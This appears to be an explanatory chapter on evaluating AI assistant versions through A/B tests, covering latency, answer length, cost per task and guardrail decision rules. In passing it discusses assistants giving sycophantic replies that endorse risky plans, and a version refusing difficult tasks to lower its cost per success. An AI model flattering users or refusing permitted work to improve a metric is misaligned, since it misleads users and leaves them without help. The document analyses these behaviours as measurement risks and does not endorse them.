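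Teams can improve time to first token without helping users. For example, an assistant could open every answer with "Good question, let me look into that" while it is still reasoning. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it continues to think or use tools, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Many users may like this, but users who need the final result still wait as long as before. Teams should therefore also measure the time until the answer is complete.

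Two versions can have the same average response time even if one sometimes makes users wait much longer. Suppose one version takes 4 seconds for every answer, while another takes 3 seconds for 90 percent of answers and 13 seconds for the rest. Both average 4 seconds, and the second has the better median. But someone who sends ten messages to the second version has a 65 percent chance of at least one 13-second wait. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of answers finish, is 4 seconds for the first version and 13 for the second. Microsoft recommends measuring time to first token at several percentiles.

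Response-time percentiles can mislead if the log includes only completed answers. When users of a slow version give up after 30 seconds, the slowest requests are missing from the data and the version looks faster than it is. The team can keep these requests and count each as lasting at least as long as the user waited. It should also measure response times on users' devices, because server timings miss delays in the network and the app.

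### Slowdown experiments in search

A team can measure how much speed matters by slowing down the current version for a random group of users and changing nothing else. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes such an experiment on Google's search engine.

| Added delay | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 4 weeks | None reported |
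| 100 milliseconds | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 milliseconds, before the results | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 200 milliseconds, after the ads | 4 weeks | −0.30% |
| 400 milliseconds | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

The effect grew over time, so a one-week test would have underestimated it. With the 400-millisecond delay, searches fell by 0.44 percent in the first three weeks and 0.74 percent in the last three. Over the five weeks after Google removed the delay, the users who had experienced it still searched 0.21 percent less than the control group.

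Searches per user can mislead because people also search more when the results are bad, as they did during the Bing bug. In Google's experiments, both groups got the same results, so the drop in searches per user is much easier to interpret.

*The Cost of Latency*, a blog post about talks at a 2009 conference, reports that slowing Bing by 2 seconds reduced queries per user by 1.8 percent and revenue per user by 4.3 percent. *Speed Matters* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) reports that by 2017, every tenth of a second Bing saved was worth $18 million a year in revenue, and it recommends using response time as a guardrail metric. However, delaying part of the right-hand column of Bing's results page by a quarter of a second had no detectable effect among almost 20 million users.

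A slowdown experiment can also help a team judge a candidate that gives better answers but responds more slowly. Suppose that delaying the current version by 1 second lowers the return rate by 0.3 percentage points, and that a candidate 2 seconds slower than the current version has a return rate 0.1 points below the control's. If the effect of delay is proportional, the slower responses lowered the return rate by 0.6 points and the better answers raised it by 0.5. The team might then try to make the candidate faster instead of abandoning it.

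### How long people will wait for an assistant

People are used to getting search results almost at once, but they may judge the wait for a written answer differently. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this with 240 people in the United States, who used GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a time to first token of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Once an answer began, its text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

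People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also found the answers less useful than the 9-second group did. The delay had no significant effect on how many messages people sent or how much they trusted the information.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 percent thought the AI was deliberating. About 14 percent said the wait was acceptable if the answer was good, and 7 percent found it frustrating or disruptive. Similarly, Fin's customers were slightly more likely to confirm that an answer had helped when it took longer to arrive.

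The study by Tan and colleagues is weak evidence for adding delays. They paid people to complete the tasks, so impatient participants had a reason to stay. They also excluded 63 people whose waits were much longer than intended, which may have made the groups less comparable.

*Worth the Wait?* estimates the effect of waiting in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, the French site for comparing two models, where visitors were free to leave. The estimate relies on delays caused by heavy demand, which were unrelated to the question asked. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1 percent.

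Most of the drop in second questions came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Across the fastest 80 percent, with typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds, the share of people who asked a second question barely changed. In the slowest tenth, the median wait was 111 seconds and the share was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth. A company that made its typical answers faster but let its slowest ones get slower could therefore lose more follow-up questions than it gained.

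By contrast, small delays accounted for most of the drop in follow-up messages on WildChat, a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for anonymous transcripts. The median response time across 4.4 million replies was 6 seconds. Compared with the fastest tenth of replies, users were 1.4 percentage points less likely to send another message after replies in the second-fastest tenth, and 2.2 points less likely after those in the slowest tenth. A response-time limit that suits one product may therefore be too loose for another.

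Follow-up questions are an imperfect measure because people also stop asking when they have what they need. On compar:IA, waiting had no detectable effect on whether visitors returned within a week. Waiting therefore seems more likely to be a mild annoyance than a reason to abandon the site, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small drop in return visits.

### When instant answers look worse

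The way text appears on the screen can change how people judge it. In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers to prompts that visitors often repeated. When someone entered one of these prompts, the site randomly showed either a new answer or a stored one from the same model. New answers took a median of 4.3 seconds to appear in full, while stored ones took 0.3 seconds.

Voters cast decisive votes on 265 texts in both gradual and near-instant form. These texts won 57 percent of the votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared almost at once. Voters were also more likely to call the near-instant version superficial or incorrect. They may have taken slow writing as a sign of effort, or found gradual text easier to follow, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

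A candidate version that saves money by reusing stored answers, or that displays its text in large bursts, could get lower ratings even if its words were the same as the current version's. To compare only the text, a team should show both versions' answers at the same pace. It can then test each version at its real pace to see which one people would rather use.

The result doesn't mean that slower writing is better. Among answers that appeared gradually, doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and 1.4 points, a range that includes zero.

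### Automatic switching in ChatGPT

The trade-off between speed and quality is much larger for reasoning models than it was for search, because extra thinking can take minutes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to decide when a question needed deeper reasoning (Fortune, 2025). Users of the free service could therefore get a slow answer without asking for one.

OpenAI removed this automatic switching for Free and Go users on December 11, 2025. They got the faster GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select Thinking for reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted to maximize choice and did not mention any effect on daily use, so the announcement is not evidence that slow answers had driven people away.

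Earlier that month, Sam Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Newsday. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February after further testing, and in September it ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers as well.

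OpenAI's release notes don't include the results of these tests, so we can't tell how much quality users gave up. Less thinking also saves the company money, so it's harder to know how much users' preferences mattered.

A/B tests may favor too little reasoning. Suppose a router sends 100 difficult questions to a slower model, which corrects 20 wrong answers but adds 30 seconds to every wait. All 100 users notice the wait. If only 5 of the 20 users who got corrected answers would have noticed the original mistake, ratings and return visits would reflect all of the delay but only a quarter of the corrections. A team could avoid this bias by having experts check answers from both arms.

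People probably accept delays more readily when they choose them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, free users can press a Think button, and paying users can set how much effort the model puts into an answer. However, the article says users largely ignored an earlier control for choosing between models. If few people use the button, many hard questions will still get quick answers.

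To find out whether the extra thinking is worthwhile, the team would have to randomize the default for similar questions. Comparing the ratings of people who press the button with everyone else's wouldn't show this, because people choose extra thinking for harder questions. The team could also test ways of making the wait easier, such as showing progress or offering a game, as OpenAI does by letting some users play Snake while ChatGPT generates an image.

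Some people will pay to avoid waiting. Of OpenAI's Pro plans, only the $500-a-month one includes an "Ultrafast" version of GPT-6 Astra. That plan also has the highest usage limits, so we can't tell from its price how much people would pay for speed alone.

### Why longer answers win

Voters favor longer answers far more clearly than faster ones. *Worth the Wait?* reports that in the compar:IA data, being 2.7 times as long as the rival answer was associated with a 13.9-point higher chance of winning. That works out to about 9.6 points for an answer twice as long. The estimate accounts for which two models wrote the answers, but longer answers may contain more useful information, so bias toward length may not explain the whole difference.

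Automated judges can also prefer longer answers. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI adjusted the scores to account for the newer model's shorter answers.

In 2024, researchers developed standard corrections for the effect of answer length on preference judgments. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between two answers, added a length-controlled win rate. This metric estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length, using a model of how length differences affect the judge's choices. LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control", which adjusts for length and for formatting such as headings and lists.

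A simple version of this correction uses the estimate from compar:IA:

adjusted win rate = observed win rate − 13.9 × ln(candidate's length ÷ current length)

Suppose a candidate writes 900 tokens where the current version writes 500, and it wins 58 percent of comparisons. The length correction is 13.9 × ln(1.8), or about 8.2 points, which lowers the win rate to 49.8 percent. The candidate's whole advantage could therefore come from length. A team should estimate the effect of length from its own users, since people on a comparison site may read answers differently.

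Correcting for length can also remove a real improvement. If the additional 400 tokens include a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, the extra length makes the answer better. The adjusted win rate estimates which version people would prefer if both gave answers of equal length, but the company will ship the version with longer answers.

Unneeded text also wastes users' time, and reading it usually takes longer than waiting for it. Microsoft estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 400 tokens are about 300 words. At 80 tokens a second, the model generates them in 5 seconds, but someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds.

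The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 to cut unnecessary detail and formatting, and to answer simple questions directly with just enough context. An assistant's ratings might fall after such a change even if it becomes more useful.

### Testing length by itself

An A/B test can separate the effect of length from the effect of the version if each version writes both short and long answers. The table gives hypothetical shares of satisfied users.

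| | About 500 tokens | About 900 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 70% | 75% |
| Candidate | 71% | 76% |

The current version normally writes 500 tokens and the candidate 900, so an ordinary A/B test would show a gain of 6 points. The other two arms show that 5 of those points come from length and only 1 from the new version. A team with room for only one additional arm should choose the current version with longer answers.

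The team next needs to find out whether the longer answers helped. Suppose experts check a sample and find that the current version completes 80 percent of tasks at either length. The extra text then made people happier without helping them complete more tasks. If the longer answers complete 84 percent of tasks, some of the 5-point gain probably reflects better help, and the team has to decide whether that help is worth the extra time and money.

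Changing only the length of answers is difficult, because a model told to write more may add useful facts as well as padding. The team could instead have a second model expand or condense each finished answer without adding or removing claims, then ask reviewers to check a sample. Rewriting takes time, so the other arms need the same delay. Users in the arms with longer answers will also wait a little longer for them to finish, as they would after a launch.

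A team needs roughly 32,000 users per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point difference in satisfaction between versions when about 73 percent of users are satisfied. Each version appears in two arms, one for each answer length, so each arm needs about 16,000 users, provided the difference between versions is the same at both lengths. The effect of length is much larger and would be clear with far fewer users.

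### What an added success costs

Suppose version A writes 500 tokens and completes 80 percent of tasks, while version B writes 900 tokens and completes 86 percent. Output costs $10 per million tokens.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer | $0.005 | $0.009 |
| Success rate | 80% | 86% |
| Average cost per success | $0.0063 | $0.0105 |
| Time to write the answer at 80 tokens a second | 6.25 seconds | 11.25 seconds |

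The average cost per success makes B look moderately more expensive. But most of B's successes would have happened with A anyway, so the company should look at what it pays for the additional ones:

cost per added success = ($0.009 − $0.005) ÷ (0.86 − 0.80) ≈ $0.067

Each added success costs more than ten times as much as A's average success. That could be well worth the money if it saves a call to a support center, but not if the assistant is only suggesting names for a pet.

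Users' time counts too. For each added success, users wait about 83 seconds longer in total, because B takes 5 seconds longer per answer. They also spend about 21 more minutes reading if they read every word.

The cost per added success is uncertain because the gain in success rate is uncertain. With 1,000 tasks per arm, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 6-point gain runs from about 2.7 to 9.3 points, so each added success could cost from 4 to 15 cents. If the interval for the gain includes zero, the cost per added success has no upper limit, and the team should report the differences in cost and success separately.

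The company pays both to generate the output and to process the prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation, although Microsoft notes that prompt tokens are much cheaper. The easiest way to save money is to reduce useless output, such as answers that break off at a length limit, because users won't miss it.

A version with shorter answers can cost more per task if people have to ask again. If one version writes 400 tokens per answer and people need an average of 1.8 answers per task, it uses 720 output tokens per task. If another writes 600 tokens per answer but people need an average of only 1.1, it uses 660. Comparing cost per answer would favor the first version, even though the second costs less per task.

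### How a small test can hide a shortage of capacity

The two arms of an A/B test often share the same servers. If the candidate writes longer answers, it can slow down the control arm as well, and the measured difference in speed will then be smaller than the true difference. In an extreme case on compar:IA, one slow model held up all other visitors' requests.

Longer answers put more load on servers at launch than during the test. Suppose 10 percent of users get a candidate that writes 900 tokens per answer instead of 500. Total output rises by only 8 percent during the test, but by 80 percent once everyone has it. Servers that handled the test easily may then respond slowly or reject requests.

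A company can simulate the full load before launch and then add users in stages. Microsoft suggests a controlled rollout for new features to make sure there is enough capacity. It recommends looking at the 90th or 95th percentile of errors from overloaded servers, because an average would hide the busiest periods.

### Cost as a guardrail or as part of the OEC

Cost works well as a guardrail when the team is trying to improve quality and the candidates cost roughly the same to run. The team picks the highest-quality candidate whose cost stays within the margin. It doesn't have to assign a monetary value to a successful conversation, which may be difficult when people use the assistant for tasks as different as tax returns and bedtime stories.

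A cost guardrail is less suitable when the choice is mainly about how much to spend, as when a team compares a small model with a large one or decides how long a model should think. A strict limit could reject a version that costs 20 percent more and is twice as useful. In such cases, the team can include cost in the overall evaluation criterion (OEC):

net value per answer = value of a success × success rate − cost per answer

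If a success is worth 5 cents, version A is better, with a net value of 3.5 cents against 3.4 for B. If a success is worth 10 cents, B is better, with 7.7 cents against 7.5 for A. The two are equal when a success is worth 6.7 cents, which is the cost of each additional success with B. The team can also subtract the value of users' waiting time. At a tenth of a cent per second, or $3.60 an hour, this raises the threshold to 15 cents.

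Net value is a better decision metric than average cost per success, which a version can lower by refusing difficult tasks. Suppose version A gets 100 tasks and completes 80 of them for a total of $0.50, or $0.0063 per success. Version B accepts only the 60 easiest tasks and completes them all for a total of $0.30, or $0.005 per success. Version B costs less per success but completes 20 fewer tasks. The net value formula counts those lost successes, provided it includes every request.

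When a new version is meant to save time or money, cost and speed can be the decision metrics, with quality as the guardrail. GitHub Copilot's developers did this in the first step of merging three models, when they aimed for shorter waits and fewer tokens without a loss in accepted code. Safety limits should always stay separate, or a large enough saving could lead a team to approve a version that gives more dangerous answers.

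### Why agents need cost per completed task

An agent may call a model dozens of times before it finishes a job, so the price of one call reveals little about the total. The team should add up everything the agent spends, including on failed attempts:

cost per completed task = cost of all attempts ÷ number of tasks completed

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | $0.02 | $0.05 |
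| Calls per task | 30 | 10 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.60 | $0.50 |
| Tasks completed | 60% | 80% |
| Cost per completed task | $1.00 | $0.63 |

Model Y costs two and a half times as much per call as Model X but less per completed task. The gap is larger if people have to repair the failures. If each repair takes $10 of an employee's time, the average task costs $4.60 with X and $2.50 with Y.

Long tasks can become expensive because the agent usually sends its earlier work back to the model with each call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to this history, the model processes 55,000 input tokens in a 10-step task and 465,000 in a 30-step task, more than eight times as many. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, which reduces the difference in cost.

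The mean can hide what matters most about waiting times, but a team needs it to budget for an agent because the company pays the total bill. Suppose 99 percent of tasks cost $0.50, while 1 percent get stuck in a loop and cost $50. The median is still $0.50, but the mean is almost $1. A spending limit on each task would help, as long as the team counts tasks stopped by the limit as failures.

The test also has to last long enough for tasks to finish. If the team counts only tasks completed by a fixed date, a version that takes on longer jobs will seem to complete fewer tasks. The team should instead set a cutoff for when tasks can start and follow every task started before it to the end.

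Time to first token hardly matters for an agent, because people can do something else while it works. The time it takes to finish the job matters more, as does the number of times the agent stops to ask a question, because an agent that needs an answer after five minutes can sit idle all night waiting for it.

Splitting a task among agents that work at the same time can also shorten the wait without lowering the cost. In October 2026, OpenAI let GPT-6 Pro divide a task among multiple agents. If four agents each write 5,000 tokens at the same time, the user waits about as long as they would for 5,000 tokens, but the company pays for 20,000.

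## Turning many metrics into one decision

A team can get clear test results on quality, safety, speed and cost and still be unsure whether to ship. It can add up the results using agreed weights, require a gain on one decision metric while limiting losses on the others, or ask people to review all the results and decide.

| Rule | What it makes explicit | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
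| Weighted sum | How much of one metric the company will give up for another | Choose the weights after seeing the results, or count nearly the same gain twice |
| One decision metric with guardrails | The goal, and the largest acceptable loss on each guardrail | Set wide margins, or leave out a metric that is likely to fail |
| Judgment by people who see the whole scorecard | The reasons for the decision, if they write them down | Find a reason to do what the most senior person wants |

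### Adding up the metrics

A weighted sum converts every effect into the same unit:

score = weight₁ × effect₁ + weight₂ × effect₂ + …

The weights determine how much of one metric the company will give up to improve another. If 1 percent more completed tasks adds 1 point and a 1 percent longer wait subtracts 0.05 points, the company is willing to make people wait up to 20 percent longer for 1 percent more completed tasks.

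*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) applies this idea to supply-chain experiments at Amazon, where a policy that raises revenue may also require more investment. Ng and Imbens combine the new results with those of past experiments, estimate the expected loss from launching and from rolling back, and choose the option with the smaller loss. If launching and rolling back cost the same, the rule is to launch whenever the expected score is above zero, even if the score isn't statistically significant.

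In one Amazon experiment, both metrics got worse, so no reasonable weights favored launching. In another, the decision depended on how much Amazon would invest for each unit of improvement in customer experience, and the method recommended launching if that amount was 100 or more.

Ng and Imbens discuss three ways to set the weights, and each has a serious weakness. Business leaders can choose them, but they often disagree. Analysts can look for weights that agree with all of the company's past decisions, but such weights may not exist, and any they find will repeat past mistakes. Analysts can also build a model that predicts, for example, how much revenue faster delivery brings in, but often nobody can check how accurate it is.

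Weighting metrics by their predicted effect on return visits is especially risky for an AI assistant. A team could reasonably use slowdown experiments to estimate how much a longer wait reduces return visits. But if it set the weight on sycophancy the same way, flattery might count as a benefit, because people often return to a flattering assistant.

### What a guardrail test has to show

A team can test a guardrail metric in two ways. In an inferiority test, the candidate passes unless there is evidence of harm. A non-inferiority test is stricter because the whole confidence interval must stay within the margin.

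The table shows four possible results for the share of replies that are sycophantic, with a margin of 0.3 percentage points.

| Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | "No significant harm" | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 points | −0.6 to 1.8 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.0 points | −0.5 to 0.5 | Pass | Fail |
| +0.1 points | 0.05 to 0.15 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.0 points | −0.2 to 0.2 | Pass | Pass |

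In the first row, the best estimate is twice the margin, but the candidate passes the inferiority test because the measurement is noisy. A team that wanted to ship could improve its chances of passing this test by grading fewer replies. With a non-inferiority test, grading fewer replies makes a harmless candidate more likely to fail.

Inferiority tests are easier to set up because they don't need a margin. Schultzberg reports in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* that teams at Spotify commonly start with them, and that almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year. Schultzberg argues that the main benefit comes from choosing a margin, which makes the team discuss what it would give up for a gain elsewhere.

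Anything that makes the arms look more alike can cause a non-inferiority test to pass a worse treatment. Drug trials have this problem when patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior one can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. In an A/B test, if a fifth of the users assigned to the candidate switch to another model, a true rise of 0.35 points in sycophantic replies will look like 0.28, which is inside the margin.

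Airbnb has used a compromise between the two kinds of test. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a system that flags an experiment for review if a metric falls by more than a threshold. The system also requires the standard error to be below a set fraction of the threshold, such as 0.8. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, it flags any statistically significant loss.

Airbnb's threshold check needs fewer users than a non-inferiority test, but it gives much weaker protection. If the standard error is 0.8 times the threshold, a change whose true loss is twice the threshold has about an 11 percent chance of passing the check. A change whose true loss equals the threshold has a 50 percent chance of passing, compared with 2.5 percent in a non-inferiority test that uses a 95 percent confidence interval.

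### Spotify's shipping rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule that Spotify uses to recommend whether to ship. It recommends shipping only if all four of these conditions hold:

- At least one success metric improves significantly.
- Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
- No success, guardrail or other monitored metric gets significantly worse.
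- No check on the quality of the test, such as the one for sample ratio mismatch, finds a problem.

The framework controls two errors in the final decision: shipping a change that doesn't help (a false positive) and rejecting one that does (a false negative). Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrail tests shouldn't be made stricter to correct for the number of metrics, although analysts usually make every test stricter to avoid false positives.

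Each additional success metric gives a useless candidate another chance to look good by luck, so the tests on success metrics need to be stricter. Additional guardrails can't help a useless candidate ship, because a candidate has to pass all of them, but each one makes a good candidate more likely to fail by bad luck.

Suppose five guardrails are statistically independent, and each has 80 percent power, meaning that it passes a harmless candidate 80 percent of the time. The chance that the candidate passes all five is

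0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

With ten guardrails, a harmless candidate has about an 11 percent chance of passing all of them. A company could run each test correctly and still reject most of its harmless candidates.

The correction divides the permitted error rates differently for the two kinds of metric. If α is the acceptable false-positive rate for the decision, β the acceptable false-negative rate, S the number of success metrics and G the number of guardrails, then

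significance level for each success metric = α ÷ S

significance level for each guardrail = α

power for every success metric and guardrail = 1 − β ÷ (G + 1)

With five guardrails and β at 20 percent, each test needs about 96.7 percent power. The candidate has to pass five guardrails and improve at least one success metric, which makes six requirements. Each has at most a 3.3 percent chance of failing, so the total risk is at most 20 percent even if the metrics are correlated. (The full version also makes a small allowance for the third and fourth conditions.)

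The researchers simulated tests of a truly good candidate with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. Without the new correction, the full rule shipped the candidate only 25.5 percent of the time. Making every test stricter, as many analysts would, raised this to 32.3 percent, while the new correction raised it to 85.9 percent. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the uncorrected rule shipped the candidate 61.8 percent of the time, because the guardrails tended to pass or fail together.

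The main drawback is that the test needs more users. Raising the power of a guardrail from 80 to 96.7 percent takes about twice as many users if the margin stays the same. This leaves fewer users for testing other ideas. Chou calculates that a company gains more by putting additional users into a new test than by adding them to existing ones, unless its significance threshold is stricter than about 0.8 percent. But that calculation leaves out guardrails, and a company with many of them has more reason to run large tests.

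Spotify's third condition is stricter than an ordinary guardrail. If response time has a 5 percent margin and gets 2 percent worse, with a confidence interval from 1 to 3 percent, the change passes the non-inferiority test. Under Spotify's rule, it still should not ship, because the slowdown is statistically significant. Schultzberg and colleagues included this condition partly to protect against margins that are too wide. In a very large test, however, the condition would block an assistant over a slowdown too small for anyone to notice.

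Guardrails affect many decisions at Spotify. The company's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments to prevent losses on secondary metrics, and that no offline evaluation had flagged those losses. It is unclear from this figure how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

### Leaving the decision to people

A fixed rule covers only the facts its writers included. People reviewing a scorecard may also know that a competitor's outage sent unusual users to the assistant during the test, or that engineers can remove the cause of a slowdown before launch. European drug regulators also leave room for judgment. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) states that passing a non-inferiority test doesn't automatically lead to a favorable decision on a drug.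 Regulators also weigh the drug's other benefits and risks and the quality of the trial.

When a test has many metrics, people may apply different standards to different candidates. Spotify's blog post *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* warns that decisions often become ad hoc when some metrics improve and others get worse. It also acknowledges that a fixed rule isn't appropriate when the decision depends partly on factors outside the experiment.

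Some of this discretion is avoidable. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to add certain guardrails because the test would then need too many users. If they still look at those metrics before deciding, the company runs the same risk without knowing its size.

### One scorecard under each rule

Suppose a test of a new model gives the results below. The team chose the weights before the test, with a 1 percent gain in task success worth 1 point.

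| Metric | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Margin | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | +1.2% | 0.4 to 2.0 | None | 1 per percent | +1.20 |
| Active days | +0.6% | 0.1 to 1.1 | None | 0.5 per percent | +0.30 |
| 90th-percentile response time | +9% | 8 to 10 | 5% | −0.05 per percent | −0.45 |
| Sycophantic replies | +0.6 points | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 points | −1 per point | −0.60 |
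| Total | | | | | +0.45 |

The weighted sum is positive, so a team that decides by expected value would ship the model. If the errors in the four measurements are independent, the interval for the score runs from −0.44 to 1.34, and there is about an 84 percent chance that the true score is above zero. A team that required a statistically significant score would not ship, because the interval includes zero.

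The verdict also depends heavily on the weights. If each additional percentage point of sycophantic replies subtracted 2 points instead of 1, the score would be −0.15. If the team instead doubled the penalty for slowness, the score would be zero. All of these weights sound reasonable, so someone who had already seen the results could get either verdict by choosing among them.

If task success is the decision metric and response time and sycophancy are guardrails, the team doesn't ship. Task success rose significantly, but the whole interval for response time is beyond its margin, so the candidate would almost certainly fail in a larger test too. Sycophancy also fails, because its interval extends to 0.9 points. The main weakness of this rule is that the team still wouldn't ship if task success had risen by 12 percent.

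A panel could decide either way. Suppose its members read a sample of the sycophantic replies and find that many endorse users' risky medical or financial plans, and also learn that an unnecessary search step causes most of the slowdown. They would probably delay the launch, fix both problems and test again. A panel under pressure to raise active days might read the same scorecard and launch now, promising to fix the problems later.

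The panel might also notice that if the team infers task success from users' reactions, some of the 1.2 percent gain may come from flattery. Flattery would then raise the weighted sum through the first row and lower it through the fourth.

| Rule | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Ship | A sycophancy penalty above 1.75 points |
| Decision metric with guardrails | Don't ship | Fixing both problems, or wider margins |
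| Judgment | Delay, or ship now | Who is on the panel and what they read |

Ng and Imbens suggest that a team can create a guardrail within a weighted sum by giving one metric a very large weight, but the large weight makes the score much noisier. Suppose a candidate has the same gains and slowdown but doesn't change sycophancy. Random error would give it a negative score about 1 percent of the time with a penalty of 1 point, and about 25 percent of the time with a penalty of 10. A large enough gain elsewhere could also outweigh any increase in sycophancy.

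Combining rules usually makes more sense for an assistant. The company can use a weighted sum for trade-offs it is willing to make, such as a slightly longer wait for a better answer, and separate guardrails for harms it doesn't want to accept in exchange for other gains. In the example, these rules would allow the slowdown but still stop the launch because of sycophancy.

A company can also compare rules on its past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how Netflix took 123 past tests and estimated how much several launch rules would have raised its north star metric in total. One rule launched the arm with the largest significant gain on the existing proxy metric, and another used a new weighted combination of metrics. The new metric did better, and Netflix adopted it. This kind of comparison can show which rule most improves the north star metric,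 but it can't show whether that rule is best for users.

### How to set a margin

A margin should reflect how much harm the company will accept. For response time, the team can calculate the margin from an experiment that deliberately slows responses. If each 1 percent increase in response time reduces active days by 0.02 percent, and the company will accept a loss of at most 0.1 percent, the margin is a 5 percent increase in response time.

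Setting a margin for sycophancy is harder because the harm may not appear in any other metric. Converting the margin into a number of replies can help. If an assistant writes a billion replies a day, a rise of 0.3 percentage points means 3 million more sycophantic replies a day. Experts could then read examples and judge whether that increase is acceptable. The company could also ask users, as drug developers are supposed to consult patients.

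The European Medicines Agency rejects choosing a non-inferiority margin because the test is large enough to check it. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss, the developer should admit that it can't show non-inferiority. Many of the harms an assistant can cause are too rare for a feasible A/B test to rule out, so a company needs to test for them before launch. By contrast, InfoQ describes how Airbnb can allow a larger threshold for experiments that cover fewer users, so that all experiments finish in about the same time. This is defensible when crossing the threshold only leads to a review, but it is a poor way to decide how much harm is acceptable.

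Even medical researchers often don't explain their margins. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (2024) found a justification in 54 percent of 114 trials. Another 21 percent gave none in documents detailed enough to have included one, and the rest had too little documentation to tell.

### Changing or waiving a margin

Teams should fix margins before the test because almost any result can pass if the margin is chosen afterwards. In the worked example, the interval for the increase in response time runs from 8 to 10 percent. Someone who has seen that interval might sincerely argue that users don't mind an 11 percent slowdown, and the candidate would pass with that margin.

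New information can sometimes justify changing the margin. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* gives the example of OVIVA, a trial of oral treatment. Its investigators expected treatment to fail in about 5 percent of the control group, but an interim analysis put the figure at about 12.5 percent. They widened the margin from 5 to 7.5 percentage points, and three oversight committees agreed. The change was legitimate because they based it on the failure rate in the control group, not on the difference between the two groups.

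An AI company could follow the same principle. If it expected 5 percent of the current version's replies to be sycophantic but the true figure is 1 percent, a margin of 0.3 percentage points now allows a 30 percent relative increase. The team could narrow the margin, but someone who hasn't seen the candidate's results should make that decision.

A company can also decide in advance how much more loss a larger benefit will allow, as *Exploring different objectives in non-inferiority trials* (2024) suggests. For example, the margin for response time could be 5 percent plus 2 percentage points for each 1 percent gain in task success, up to a total of 10 percent. The cap prevents a huge gain from justifying an unlimited slowdown. To avoid rewarding luck, the team would use the lower end of the interval for task success. In the worked example that is 0.4 percent, so the margin would be 5.8 percent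 and the candidate would still fail. The European Medicines Agency does not allow developers to widen a margin because of benefits they expect, but here the team has to demonstrate the benefit first.

Companies still need a way to waive a guardrail, since no rule anticipates every case. At Airbnb, the affected teams and other stakeholders review each flagged experiment. InfoQ reports that about 25 experiments were flagged each month and that the company stopped roughly 20 percent of them. Airbnb may have designed the system to flag too many experiments rather than too few. But if a company waives a safety guardrail four times out of five, its employees will soon treat it as a formality.

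The head of a product could reasonably waive a limit on cost or speed, since they are usually responsible for the consequences. Only someone whose success doesn't depend on growth should be able to waive a safety guardrail. Each waiver should record who approved it and why, and should expire on a fixed date so that the exception doesn't become the standard.

### Small losses over many launches

Losses that each pass a guardrail can still add up. If a company launches 12 versions in a year and each is 4 percent slower than the last, all of them are within a 5 percent margin, but the assistant ends the year about 60 percent slower (1.04¹² ≈ 1.60).

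Medical researchers call it biocreep when a slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial, becomes the standard treatment, and then serves as the comparison for the next drug. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined how well the margins in 174 trials protected against this, using simulations to estimate the chance that a treatment that passed was truly worse than the one it was compared with.

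The chance that a new treatment was actually worse despite passing the margin depends on how many of the new treatments were worse to begin with. If 69 percent were, the median chance across the trials was 56 percent. If half were, the average chance was 36 percent. The margins filtered out some inferior treatments but let many through.

An assistant may be closer to the worse case on some guardrails, such as latency. If engineers keep improving answers by making them longer or adding more reasoning, most candidates will be slower than the version they replace. A larger test is more likely to pass a candidate whose loss is smaller than the margin. A candidate whose true loss is half the margin passes a guardrail designed for 80 percent power about 34 percent of the time. With the 96.7 percent power that Spotify's correction requires for five guardrails, the same candidate passes about 54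 percent of the time.

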